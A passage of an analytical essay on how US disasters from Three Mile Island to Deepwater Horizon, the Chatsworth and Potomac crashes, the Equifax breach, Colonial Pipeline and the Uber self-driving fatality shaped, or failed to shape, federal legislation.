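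The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimated that about two million people near Three Mile Island received an average dose of 1 millirem above natural background radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem, roughly what people in the area receive from natural sources in a year. Two days into the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people fled.

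Nobody could identify anyone killed by the radiation from Three Mile Island. Some residents and researchers believed that the plant had released more radiation than officially estimated and had caused cancers. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed the claims of about 2,000 people for lack of evidence. The accident frightened people and damaged the reactor, but the public never agreed on whether it had victims or who they were.

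President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Its report of October 1979 concluded that the radiation would cause either no extra cancers or too few to detect, and that the main harm to health was mental stress. The commission was much harsher about the people running and regulating the plant, finding that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. The operators were poorly trained for such an emergency and had a confusing control room. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

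The changes that followed were large, but most of them did not need a new statute:

- **The regulator:** The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year. It ordered better instruments and control rooms, more training on simulators, and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant.
- **The industry:** In December 1979 the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate one another's plants.
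- **The president:** Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chair more power through a reorganisation plan. He also moved emergency planning outside the plants to the new Federal Emergency Management Agency.
- **Congress:** A 1980 law authorising the NRC's budget tied new operating licences to emergency plans and raised the maximum fine for a violation. The House had rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits.

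### Birkland's explanation

Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, attributes the difference to the kind of harm and the state of the political field. The Exxon Valdez caused highly visible damage, and public outrage over it ended the legislative deadlock. The effects of Three Mile Island were intangible, and the political field was already highly polarised. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event, and that their success depends partly on who is already organised around it.

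After the Exxon Valdez spill, oil companies could dispute liability limits and hull requirements, but they could hardly tell Alaskans that their safeguards had worked. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry could argue that the containment had worked even though the core had melted. Opponents of nuclear power could answer that experts had called such an accident nearly impossible, so both sides found evidence for what they already believed.

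The cases differed in other ways too. Congress had been negotiating an oil spill bill for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez spill, but no comparable nuclear safety bill was pending in 1979. The NRC could also order most of the needed changes under its existing powers, while no agency could have created a billion-dollar compensation fund or settled the preemption dispute. Congress might therefore have legislated less after Three Mile Island even if its members had been united in alarm, and two cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

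### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up a well that the oil company BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven workers. The well leaked for 87 days, with a live video feed from the seabed for much of that time. It released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez by any official estimate. If visible harm and a company to blame were enough to produce legislation, this disaster should have led to at least as much of it as the Exxon Valdez spill did.

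Congress had an obvious gap in the law to fix. Under the 1990 Act, the company responsible for an offshore well had to pay all the costs of removing the oil, but its liability for other damage was capped at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or broken a federal rule. Losses to fishing and tourism were clearly going to exceed that. In June, under pressure from President Obama, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims.

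On 30 July the House passed the Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources (CLEAR) Act by 209 votes to 193. It would have removed the cap, set stricter standards for drilling and reorganised the agency that regulated it. The House had also voted 420 to 1 to let the president's commission on the spill subpoena documents and testimony, but the commission finished its work without that power.

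The Senate passed neither the CLEAR Act nor a substitute. In May, Republicans had blocked requests for unanimous consent to a bill raising the liability cap to $10 billion. Harry Reid, the majority leader, then prepared a package that removed the cap. Democrats held 59 seats, one short of the number needed to end debate, and Democratic senators Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska objected that unlimited liability would drive smaller companies out of offshore drilling. Reid gave up on holding a vote before the August recess, and in November Republicans won control of the House.

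After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for several months. It also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected money from oil leases and policed their safety, and by October 2011 it had given those jobs to separate agencies. New rules in 2010 covered well design, cementing and safety management. A 2016 rule covered blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. Deepwater Horizon's had failed to do so.

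Congress did pass one substantial law about the spill, the RESTORE Act of 2012, which sent 80 percent of the Clean Water Act civil penalties to the Gulf states for restoration and economic recovery. It passed as part of a large transport bill and did nothing to make drilling safer.

### Why visible damage was not enough in 2010

Polarisation is the explanation closest to Birkland's, and it clearly matters. In 1990 members of both parties felt that voters wanted them to act, and nobody voted against the final bill. In 2010 most Republicans were prepared to oppose tougher liability for an oil company during the largest marine spill in American history. But the unanimous votes of 1990 exaggerate the contrast, because the final bill was a compromise that still limited liability in ordinary cases. When the House voted in 1989 on unlimited liability for mere negligence, it split 213 to 207, and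 the 2010 bills went further than that proposal.

Regional interests also help explain why some Democrats resisted. Oil-state members had fought parts of the 1990 Act too, so their presence alone cannot account for the failure. I think the difference was who would bear the cost. The 1990 rules fell mostly on shipping companies, many of them foreign, and protected Alaska's right to sue. In 2010 Louisiana had both the oiled coast and thousands of offshore drilling jobs, which the suspension of drilling was already threatening. Its politicians could be furious with BP and still oppose a bill that made drilling more expensive, but they were happy to support the RESTORE Act, which brought money to the state.

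A law passed after one disaster can reduce the pressure for a better one after the next. The 1990 Act had already put the government in charge of major cleanups, made spillers pay for them and created a fund, which also made a second law less urgent after Deepwater Horizon. BP's $20 billion then removed the most embarrassing consequence of the $75 million liability cap, but the cap remained in place for the next company.

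Senate procedure probably mattered as much as any of these. In 1989 the main obstacle to the states' position had been the House, where a simple majority on the floor could overcome it. In 2010 the House passed its bill, but 41 senators could block a bill in the Senate. An accident that persuaded the same number of legislators could therefore have broken the deadlock in 1989 but not in 2010.

Executive action probably weakened the case for legislation too, since senators could see the Interior Department reforming the regulator and writing rules. But executive action cannot explain the fight over liability, because the department could adjust the liability cap for inflation but could not abolish it. Rules are also easier to undo than statutes. In 2019 the Trump administration loosened parts of the 2016 rule on blowout preventers without a vote in Congress.

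## A train crash in 2008 and a midair collision in 2025

After Deepwater Horizon, senators disagreed about who should bear the cost of a tougher law. Two transport crashes had a more obvious remedy. In September 2008 a commuter train hit a freight train at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, killing 25 people. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. For years before each crash, federal investigators had recommended a technology that could have helped prevent it. Congress required the train technology 34 days after Chatsworth, but more than 22 months after the Washington collision it had not yet passed a law requiring the aviation technology.

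### A backup for an engineer who misses a red signal

On the afternoon of 12 September 2008, the engineer driving Metrolink train 111 was sending text messages. He passed a red signal, and his train hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The collision pushed his locomotive about 52 feet into the first passenger coach, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*. The NTSB investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. It blamed the texting and said the lack of positive train control had contributed.

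Positive train control tracks a train's location, how fast it may go and how far it has permission to travel. If the train exceeds either limit, onboard equipment slows or stops it. Without such a system, an engineer may have to see and obey each signal with no automatic backup if they make a mistake.

The NTSB first asked for something like this in 1970, when it recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) study automatic train control. It put the technology on its first list of "most wanted" improvements in 1990. The FRA was not persuaded that the benefits justified the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*, an advisory committee estimated that the largest railroads would spend between $1.2 billion and $7.8 billion over 20 years to avoid accidents costing $500 million to $850 million. In 2005 the FRA set standards for the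 systems but did not require railroads to install them.

Train collisions kill few people compared with other rail accidents. In the ten years to February 2016, trespassers and people at road crossings made up 95 percent of rail deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, and the technology would have saved very few of them. The Chatsworth crash did little to change that proportion, but it gave supporters of a mandate 25 deaths they could trace to missing equipment.

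### A rail bill that both chambers had already passed

An earlier accident was one of the reasons members of Congress introduced the rail bill, the Federal Railroad Safety Improvement Act, in May 2007. In January 2005 a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked train. Chlorine gas escaped, killing nine people and forcing 5,400 to leave their homes. Congress also needed to replace the law that had authorised the FRA's safety programmes until it expired in 1998.

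The House passed the bill 377 to 38 in October 2007, giving the largest railroads until the end of 2014 to install positive train control. The Senate passed its version by unanimous consent on 1 August 2008, with a deadline of 2018. Neither version included a penalty for missing the deadline. The Bush administration called a fixed date arbitrary and premature, and the railroads' trade association also opposed setting one.

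The Los Angeles Times' *Accord reached on rail bill* reported that the measure "had stalled" before Chatsworth. That seems too strong. The two chambers still had to agree on a text, but the Senate had passed its version only six weeks earlier, and opponents had not stopped the bill in either chamber.

Within days of the crash, California's senators, Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer, introduced a bill that set a 2012 deadline for collision avoidance systems on lines the government designated. Three California representatives introduced a companion bill and complained in a press release, *Schiff Waxman Gallegly introduce legislation to require collision avoidance systems*, that the legislation already pending had weak penalties and late deadlines. They hoped to add their provisions to that legislation.

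They got part of what they wanted. On 24 September the House approved a final text that required the largest railroads, and all intercity and commuter passenger railroads, to install the technology by the end of 2015. The requirement covered main lines that carried passengers or gases that are poisonous to inhale. The text also let the government fine railroads that failed to comply, according to a Senate notice, *House Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 2095* (2008). The 2015 deadline was three years earlier than the Senate's but a year later than the one the House had approved before the crash.

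Negotiators also combined the safety bill with one that authorised $13 billion for Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, and other passenger rail. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas told the Senate that the crash had "spurred us" to combine the bills, according to the Congressional Record (2008). The Amtrak money then led Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma to block the package, according to *Rail Safety Bill Mired In Amtrak Politics* (Dawid, 2008). On 29 September, 69 senators voted to end debate, nine more than needed. The Senate passed the package by 74 to 24 on 1 October, and President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October.

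The Chatsworth crash therefore led Congress to toughen a bill and speed it through its last stage. A weaker version might well have passed without the crash, that autumn or in the next Congress, so the 2008 law is poor evidence that an accident can overcome determined opposition.

### Twelve years to full operation

The railroads had seven years to comply. Around the time of the crash, the FRA estimated that a nationwide system would cost more than $2.3 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Crash reinforces lawmakers’ push for updated rail safety systems*. The agency later raised its estimate to about $14 billion. Railroads also had to find enough radio spectrum in cities and make their systems work on one another's tracks.

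In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that most railroads expected to miss the deadline. The industry was already asking for an extension to 2020. That December a commuter train entered a curve in the Bronx at 82 miles per hour, where the limit was 30, and four passengers died. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia at 106 miles per hour on a curve where the limit was 50, killing eight. The NTSB found that positive train control would have prevented the Philadelphia crash.

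When the Amtrak train derailed, the railroads had seemed almost certain to win a delay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lobbying undercuts deadline for train safety* (2015). They still won it in October 2015, when both chambers voted overwhelmingly to move the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. The railroads had lobbied hard, but they also had a practical argument they had lacked in 2008, because most of them could not have finished the work in the remaining two months.

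On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the technology was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that required it. This was two days before the last possible deadline and more than 12 years after Chatsworth. The original mandate covered roughly 70,000 miles of track, but the agency later exempted lines that would no longer carry passengers or poisonous gas.

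### Broadcasting a position and receiving one

The aviation technology, Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), has two parts. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position and altitude to controllers and other aircraft. ADS-B In receives information about nearby traffic and shows it to the pilots, and some equipment also gives alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required most aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B Out since 2020, but it has never required ADS-B In.

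The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The FAA resisted because of the cost, much as the FRA had resisted train control. But an FAA official had endorsed a mandate by October 2025, according to CAPA's *US Senators reach agreement to advance ROTOR Act*.

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, killing all 64 people on the plane and the helicopter's crew of three. It was the deadliest plane crash on American soil since 2001. The plane, a regional jet from Wichita, Kansas, was approaching Reagan airport. The helicopter was on a training flight, flying above its maximum permitted altitude with its ADS-B Out off.

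The jet's existing collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but it does not tell pilots to climb or descend that close to the ground. The NTSB calculated that an alerting system using ADS-B could have warned the crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). The crew actually had 19 seconds of warning. Besides the missing equipment, the NTSB faulted the helicopter routes and the way the FAA and the Army had managed risk, and it made 50 recommendations.

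The FAA could fix some of this itself. Within months it required government helicopters near the airport to broadcast their positions, and in May 2025 it barred Army helicopter flights around the Pentagon after another close call.

### The ROTOR Act, the ALERT Act and the Pentagon

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act in July 2025. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a rival bill that month. In October they agreed on a single bill, which the committee approved unanimously. The bill required ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already had to carry ADS-B Out. It also ended the exemption that let military helicopters switch off their broadcasts on training flights (Shepardson, 2025, *UPDATE 2-US senators announce deal on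 aviation safety legislation*).

Supporters tried and failed to attach ROTOR to the annual defence authorisation, a must-pass bill. Instead, Section 373 of that bill let the military waive the broadcasting requirement for training flights around Washington. Cruz complained that the provision "was airdropped in at the last moment", according to The Independent's *Sen. Cruz wants restrictions on military flights approved soon*. Removing it would have sent the whole bill back to the House and could have delayed pay rises for soldiers, so Congress enacted it less than a year after the collision, even though the victims' families wanted stricter rules.

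In December the Senate passed ROTOR separately by unanimous consent, with language to undo Section 373. The Pentagon said at the time that it supported ROTOR, according to KSL's *Senate unanimously approves military helicopter safety legislation*.

On 19 February 2026 the leaders of the House Transportation and Armed Services committees, from both parties, released their own draft bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act. It responded to all 50 NTSB recommendations but left the FAA to decide which collision-avoidance equipment to require. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the draft did not carry out the board's recommendation on ADS-B In. She had told senators the week before that the crash would not have happened if ROTOR had been law.

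A source told Roll Call that ALERT's sponsors feared losing momentum if ROTOR passed first (*Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill*, 2026). The families wrote to House leaders that passing ROTOR would not prevent further reform. Later that month, ROTOR failed in the House by one vote, according to CBS News, after the Pentagon withdrew its support over the bill's requirements for military aircraft.

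The House Transportation Committee then approved a revised ALERT Act by 62 to 0. The bill set a 2031 deadline for collision-avoidance equipment and accepted portable ADS-B receivers as an alternative. Military helicopters training around Washington would have to broadcast their positions, except on sensitive missions or with a waiver. The NTSB now said the bill addressed its recommendations, but the main pilots' union wanted full ADS-B In systems built into airliners, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. The full House passed ALERT by 396 to 10 in April. Cruz and Cantwell opposed the bill, and the two chambers spent the next seven months negotiating.

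On 17 November 2026, at an event the families organised outside the Capitol, Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. The agreement did not settle the military's obligations, which the Armed Services committees were still negotiating. Representative Rick Larsen of Washington, a sponsor of ALERT, told a reporter that no major sticking points remained, while Cantwell stressed that there was no deal on the military provisions, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. The negotiators had no bill text to show, and no final text or vote appears to have followed by 4 December.

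### Why the deadlier crash took longer

Chatsworth came near the end of the rail bill's passage, while the Washington collision came before anyone had written ROTOR:

| Stage | Positive train control | ADS-B In |
|---|---|---|
| First NTSB recommendation | 1970 | 2008 |
| Crash | September 2008 | January 2025 |
| Bill introduced | May 2007 | July 2025 |
| Bill became law | October 2008 | Not by 4 December 2026 |
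| Compliance | Deadline of 2015, completed in December 2020 | Proposed deadline of 2031 |

The rail bill took 17 months from introduction to signature. ROTOR had been introduced 16 months before Cruz and Cantwell announced their agreement. The rail bill became law three years and nine months after Graniteville, the accident that helped prompt it. By either measure, Congress's response to the 2025 collision looks fairly ordinary, and most of the contrast between 34 days and 22 months comes from how far the rail bill had advanced before the 2008 crash.

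That still doesn't explain why ROTOR failed in the House after every senator had let it through. It failed partly because committees were competing. Almost the entire House was willing to vote for an aviation safety bill in April, so the disagreement was over which one. But the House and Senate also had competing rail bills in 2008, with deadlines four years apart, and they reached a compromise 12 days after Chatsworth. Each chamber had already passed its bill by then, and Congress was about to leave for an election. In February 2026 the House sponsors had only just published their bill, and they had more to lose by accepting the Senate's.

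Cost does not seem to have been decisive. The rail mandate was expensive and the railroads objected to the deadline, yet Congress passed it within weeks of the crash. In aviation, ROTOR already let owners of small private aircraft use cheaper equipment, such as portable receivers. Cost probably prolonged the argument over which equipment would qualify, but the negotiators settled the civil requirements in November 2026 and left the military ones open.

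The military's involvement best explains what remains unresolved. The Pentagon has no vote in Congress, so it is not formally a veto player, but it has influential allies on the Armed Services committees. Its reversal may have decided the February vote, but ALERT appeared the same month, and either could have been enough because the margin was one vote. If the helicopter had belonged to a private company, the defence bill would probably not have contained a waiver for it, and the Armed Services committees would have had little reason to get involved.

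The families had an unusually strong case against the Army. Its helicopter had been flying too high without broadcasting its position, and the government had admitted liability for the crash, according to Plane & Pilot's *ROTOR Act Set for Passage in Senate*. The Pentagon could still argue that doing so endangers the security of military aircraft. The railroads in 2008 could argue only about money and timing, and no bill that Congress felt it had to pass included a waiver for them.

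## The Equifax breach and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Unlike the families of those who died at Chatsworth and over the Potomac, people whose data is stolen often can't tell whether it has hurt them. In 2017 hackers took the records of nearly half the American population from Equifax, a credit bureau, and Congress passed no general law on data security or privacy. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to stop pumping fuel to the East Coast for several days. Ten months later, Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The two kinds of law differed greatly in what they required of companies, so the contrast doesn't establish that empty filling stations move legislators and stolen records do not.

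### A known flaw at Equifax

Equifax collects information about people's debts and payments and sells it to lenders, so most people in its files never chose to deal with it. On 8 March 2017, a government team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites. Equifax sent the warning to its staff, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have installed the fix did not receive it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Data Protection* (2018). A scan the following week also missed the flaw.

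On 13 May attackers entered the Equifax website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them into 48 more databases. Equifax had a device that inspected encrypted traffic for signs of an attack, but it was not working because a digital certificate had expired months earlier. The attackers ran about 9,000 queries over roughly 76 days. Staff noticed the intrusion when they renewed the certificate on 29 July.

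Equifax disclosed the breach to the public on 7 September. Its count of American victims eventually reached 148 million, or 56 percent of adults, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). The committee's Republican staff called the breach "entirely preventable". The stolen data included Social Security numbers, which are useful to identity thieves and very hard to change.

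### Why few victims could prove a loss

Suppose that in 2019 someone used a woman's Social Security number to open a credit card in her name. Equifax had exposed her number, but her health insurer or a former employer might have exposed it too, and she probably could not find out which of them was the thief's source.

Consumers and others filed more than 200 lawsuits over the Equifax breach within two months of its announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Hundreds of Equifax Data Breach Lawsuits Have Been Filed* (2017) explains that anyone suing in federal court had to show a real injury that Equifax had caused. Courts disagreed about whether a higher risk of identity theft counted as an injury. Even victims of identity theft would have to show that it came from this breach and not another.

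Linking data breaches to identity theft was already difficult before the Equifax breach. In a 2007 report, GAO examined the 24 largest breaches that the media had reported between January 2000 and June 2005. It found evidence of fraud after four of them and no clear evidence linking 18 others to identity theft. It did not have enough information to judge the remaining two.

The Equifax data may not have reached ordinary criminals. In February 2020 the Justice Department charged four Chinese military officers with the theft. Krebs on Security (2020), a site that investigates computer crime, reported that there was still no sign of a data collection close to the size of Equifax's on sale. If the hackers wanted the data for espionage, most of the people in the files may never be defrauded because of it, though GAO's *Data Breaches* (2019) cautions that governments can wait years to use stolen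 data.

People knew how Equifax had lost the data, but few could testify at a hearing about a loss that the breach had certainly caused.

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million to settle with federal agencies and the states, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019). Up to $425 million was for consumers, or less than $3 for each of the 147 million people affected. Equifax also had to improve its security and submit to an outside assessment every two years. The agencies reached the settlement under existing laws, but the FTC had no power to inspect credit bureaus routinely and generally had to wait until something went wrong.

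### What Congress and the states did about Equifax

Congress had been working on data breach bills since at least 2009. In October 2017 Consumer Reports (2017) complained to the Senate of "years of failed bills and stalled debates". Committees in both chambers questioned Richard Smith, who had just resigned as Equifax's chief executive. Members introduced bills to set security standards for credit bureaus and require companies to notify victims within 30 days. In January 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner proposed a bill to fine credit bureaus automatically, starting at $100 for each person whose data they lost. The bill would have removed the need to prove a loss, but Congress did not pass it.

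Congress made credit freezes free through a law enacted in May 2018, whose main purpose was to loosen banking rules. A freeze stops lenders from seeing a person's credit report, which makes it harder for a thief to open an account in that person's name. The provision cost the three national credit bureaus some fees, but it did not require anyone to protect data better.

Congress also made it harder for consumers to sue financial companies. In July 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule against contract clauses that prevent customers from joining class actions. After the breach, the Benton Institute's *Equifax data breach focuses Washington's attention on security of sensitive personal information* suggested that the scandal could stop Republican efforts to limit such companies' liability. But on 24 October, less than seven weeks after Equifax's announcement, the Senate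 voted 51 to 50 to repeal the rule, with the vice president breaking the tie.

The states did more. They had already enacted seven breach notification laws in 2016 and 2017, and legislators introduced at least four more bills within three weeks of the announcement, according to Rieper and Crawley (2017). In 2018 Alabama and South Dakota became the last two states to require companies to tell people about breaches. A 2019 Massachusetts law requires companies that lose Social Security numbers to provide at least 18 months of free credit monitoring, or 42 months if the company is a credit bureau.

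California passed a general privacy law in June 2018. It lets residents claim between $100 and $750 after certain breaches without proving a financial loss, which addresses the main difficulty that Equifax's victims faced in court. But legislators passed it largely to head off a stricter ballot initiative, so the Equifax breach was at most part of the reason.

### The federal privacy bills

As more states acted, preemption became a bigger obstacle to a federal law. Businesses wanted full preemption, which consumer groups and many Democrats opposed. They also disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue. Businesses feared class actions over technical violations, while supporters of the right to sue doubted that a federal agency could enforce the law alone.

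Two later bills came closest to settling these disputes:

- **American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022):** A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. It would have preempted most state privacy laws and given individuals a limited right to sue. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it protected Californians less well than their own law, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement too weak. Neither chamber voted on it.
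- **American Privacy Rights Act (2024):** Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, negotiated a new version with a stronger right to sue. House Republican leaders opposed it, and in June 2024 the committee cancelled its vote.

Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law or a general breach notification law. The Equifax breach did little to settle the dispute over either one. It was a good argument for stronger security, but people who disagreed about whether federal law should override state laws could already agree on that.

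### The pipeline shutdown

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline discovered that criminals had encrypted some of its business computers and were demanding a ransom. They had got in through an old account protected only by a password. The company shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, in case the attack spread to the controls. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, roughly half of which the government later recovered.

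The pipeline restarted on 12 May, but deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, which made the shortages worse, and at one point most filling stations in Washington, DC, had no fuel. People could tell for themselves whether the shutdown had affected them.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. It had relied on voluntary guidelines, in keeping with a federal policy of regulating critical infrastructure only as a last resort (Congressional Research Service, 2021). On 27 May, 20 days after Colonial found the attack, the TSA ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and appoint someone to coordinate their security. In July it ordered them to adopt specific defences against ransomware and prepare recovery plans.

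The TSA could issue its orders quickly because it already had the legal power, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did after Three Mile Island. Companies complained that the orders were too rigid, and in 2022 the agency gave them more time to report and more choice in their defences.

### How incident reporting became law

Congress had considered tougher cybersecurity rules long before the Colonial shutdown. In 2012 a bill on security standards for critical infrastructure won 52 votes in the Senate, eight short of the 60 needed to end debate. Its sponsors had already made the standards voluntary to try to win over business groups. In 2015 Congress passed a law that encouraged companies to share information about threats and protected them from lawsuits if they did, but did not require them to report attacks.

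The SolarWinds intrusion, which became public in December 2020, gave supporters of mandatory reporting a much better argument. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software and used it to enter about nine federal agencies and 100 companies. The government found out because FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, chose to disclose the attack. Members of Congress began discussing a reporting requirement that winter, several months before the Colonial attack.

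The bill then advanced as follows:

- **September 2021:** Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman proposed a reporting requirement. Peters cited both SolarWinds and Colonial, as TechTarget reported. On 23 September the House passed its own version as part of the annual defence authorisation.
- **December 2021:** Negotiators left incident reporting out of the final defence bill. Republican senators had disputed which businesses should have to report ransom payments, and the House sponsors complained that the two sides settled this only after the deadline for adding text.
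- **24 February 2022:** Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Biden warned of possible cyberattacks on American companies.
- **1 March 2022:** The Senate passed the reporting requirement unanimously in a larger cybersecurity bill.
- **9 and 10 March 2022:** The House and then the Senate passed a bill to fund the government, with the reporting requirement attached, according to Landers (2022). Biden signed it on 15 March.

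The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires covered companies to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress passed the act as part of a spending bill, despite the Justice Department's objection that the reports would not go directly to the FBI.

Accounts from the time differ on what led Congress to pass the Act. *New US Law to Require Cyber Incident Reports* (2022), by Rapid7, a security company that supported the Act, traces it to SolarWinds and says the conflict in Ukraine added momentum. *Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Critical Infrastructure Sectors Signed into Law* (2022), by the law firm Holland & Knight, emphasises fear of Russian retaliation but adds that Colonial and other ransomware attacks had made Congress aware of what a cyberattack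 could do to the public.

The contents of the Act suggest that different incidents led to different provisions. SolarWinds was espionage and nobody paid a ransom, so it explains the general duty to report but not the 24-hour rule on ransom payments. Colonial and the other ransomware attacks of 2021 are the obvious reason for that rule. But negotiators left the measure out of the defence bill in December 2021, seven months after Colonial, so any remaining alarm was not enough to pass it then.

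The invasion of Ukraine probably explains why the Senate acted so quickly in March, but the bill may not have needed the invasion to pass. Its supporters had settled the dispute over ransom payments in December and reintroduced the bill in early February, before the invasion. They could have attached it to another must-pass bill later in the year.

The Act would not have kept the pipeline open either. Colonial contacted the FBI the day it discovered the attack, and reporting an attack cannot prevent it once criminals have encrypted a company's computers. The TSA's July order, which required better defences, addressed what had gone wrong much more directly.

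### A rule still under review

Companies do not have to report anything under the Act until CISA finishes a rule defining who must report and what counts as a substantial incident. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, on or near schedule, but businesses objected to its breadth and its overlap with other reporting requirements. The agency then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *US*, 2026; MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026).

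CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk, more than four and a half years after Biden signed the Act. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The TSA's first order, by contrast, had pipeline companies reporting incidents within weeks of the Colonial attack.

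### What each law would have cost

The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA estimated that it would cost them about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $400 a year each. In return, the Act limits how these reports can be used in lawsuits and by regulators.

A comprehensive privacy law would require much more. Data brokers and advertisers might have to stop collecting or selling information they profit from. Many other companies would have to change how they store data and answer requests from consumers, and a right to sue could expose all of them to class actions. These companies would have good reason to fight such a law even if every victim of the Equifax breach could prove a loss.

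Comparing Equifax with Colonial therefore can't isolate the effect of the type of harm, but in both cases Congress passed the cheaper measure. After Equifax, it made credit freezes free within nine months, although the harm was diffuse, while security standards for credit bureaus failed. After Colonial, it required reports but did not impose security standards on critical infrastructure generally, although the disruption had been obvious to millions of people.

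Preemption mattered as well as cost. A national breach notification law would also have been fairly cheap, since companies were already notifying people under state laws, but Congress could not have passed one without settling the dispute over whether it would preempt those laws. No state required companies to report attacks to CISA, so Congress could create that duty without overriding state law.

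## Deaths and injuries caused by driverless cars

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and its sensors and cameras recorded how it happened. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Both accidents had an obvious victim and a well-known company to blame, whereas victims of the Equifax breach could rarely prove who had harmed them. Even so, Congress has not passed a law to regulate driverless cars. The industry wanted the main bill before Congress in 2018, so Herzberg's death helped the bill's opponents more than its supporters.

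### What went wrong in Tempe

On the night of 18 March, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road and predicted instead that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

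The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency before braking, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and in that situation the software was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound a warning.

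The car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

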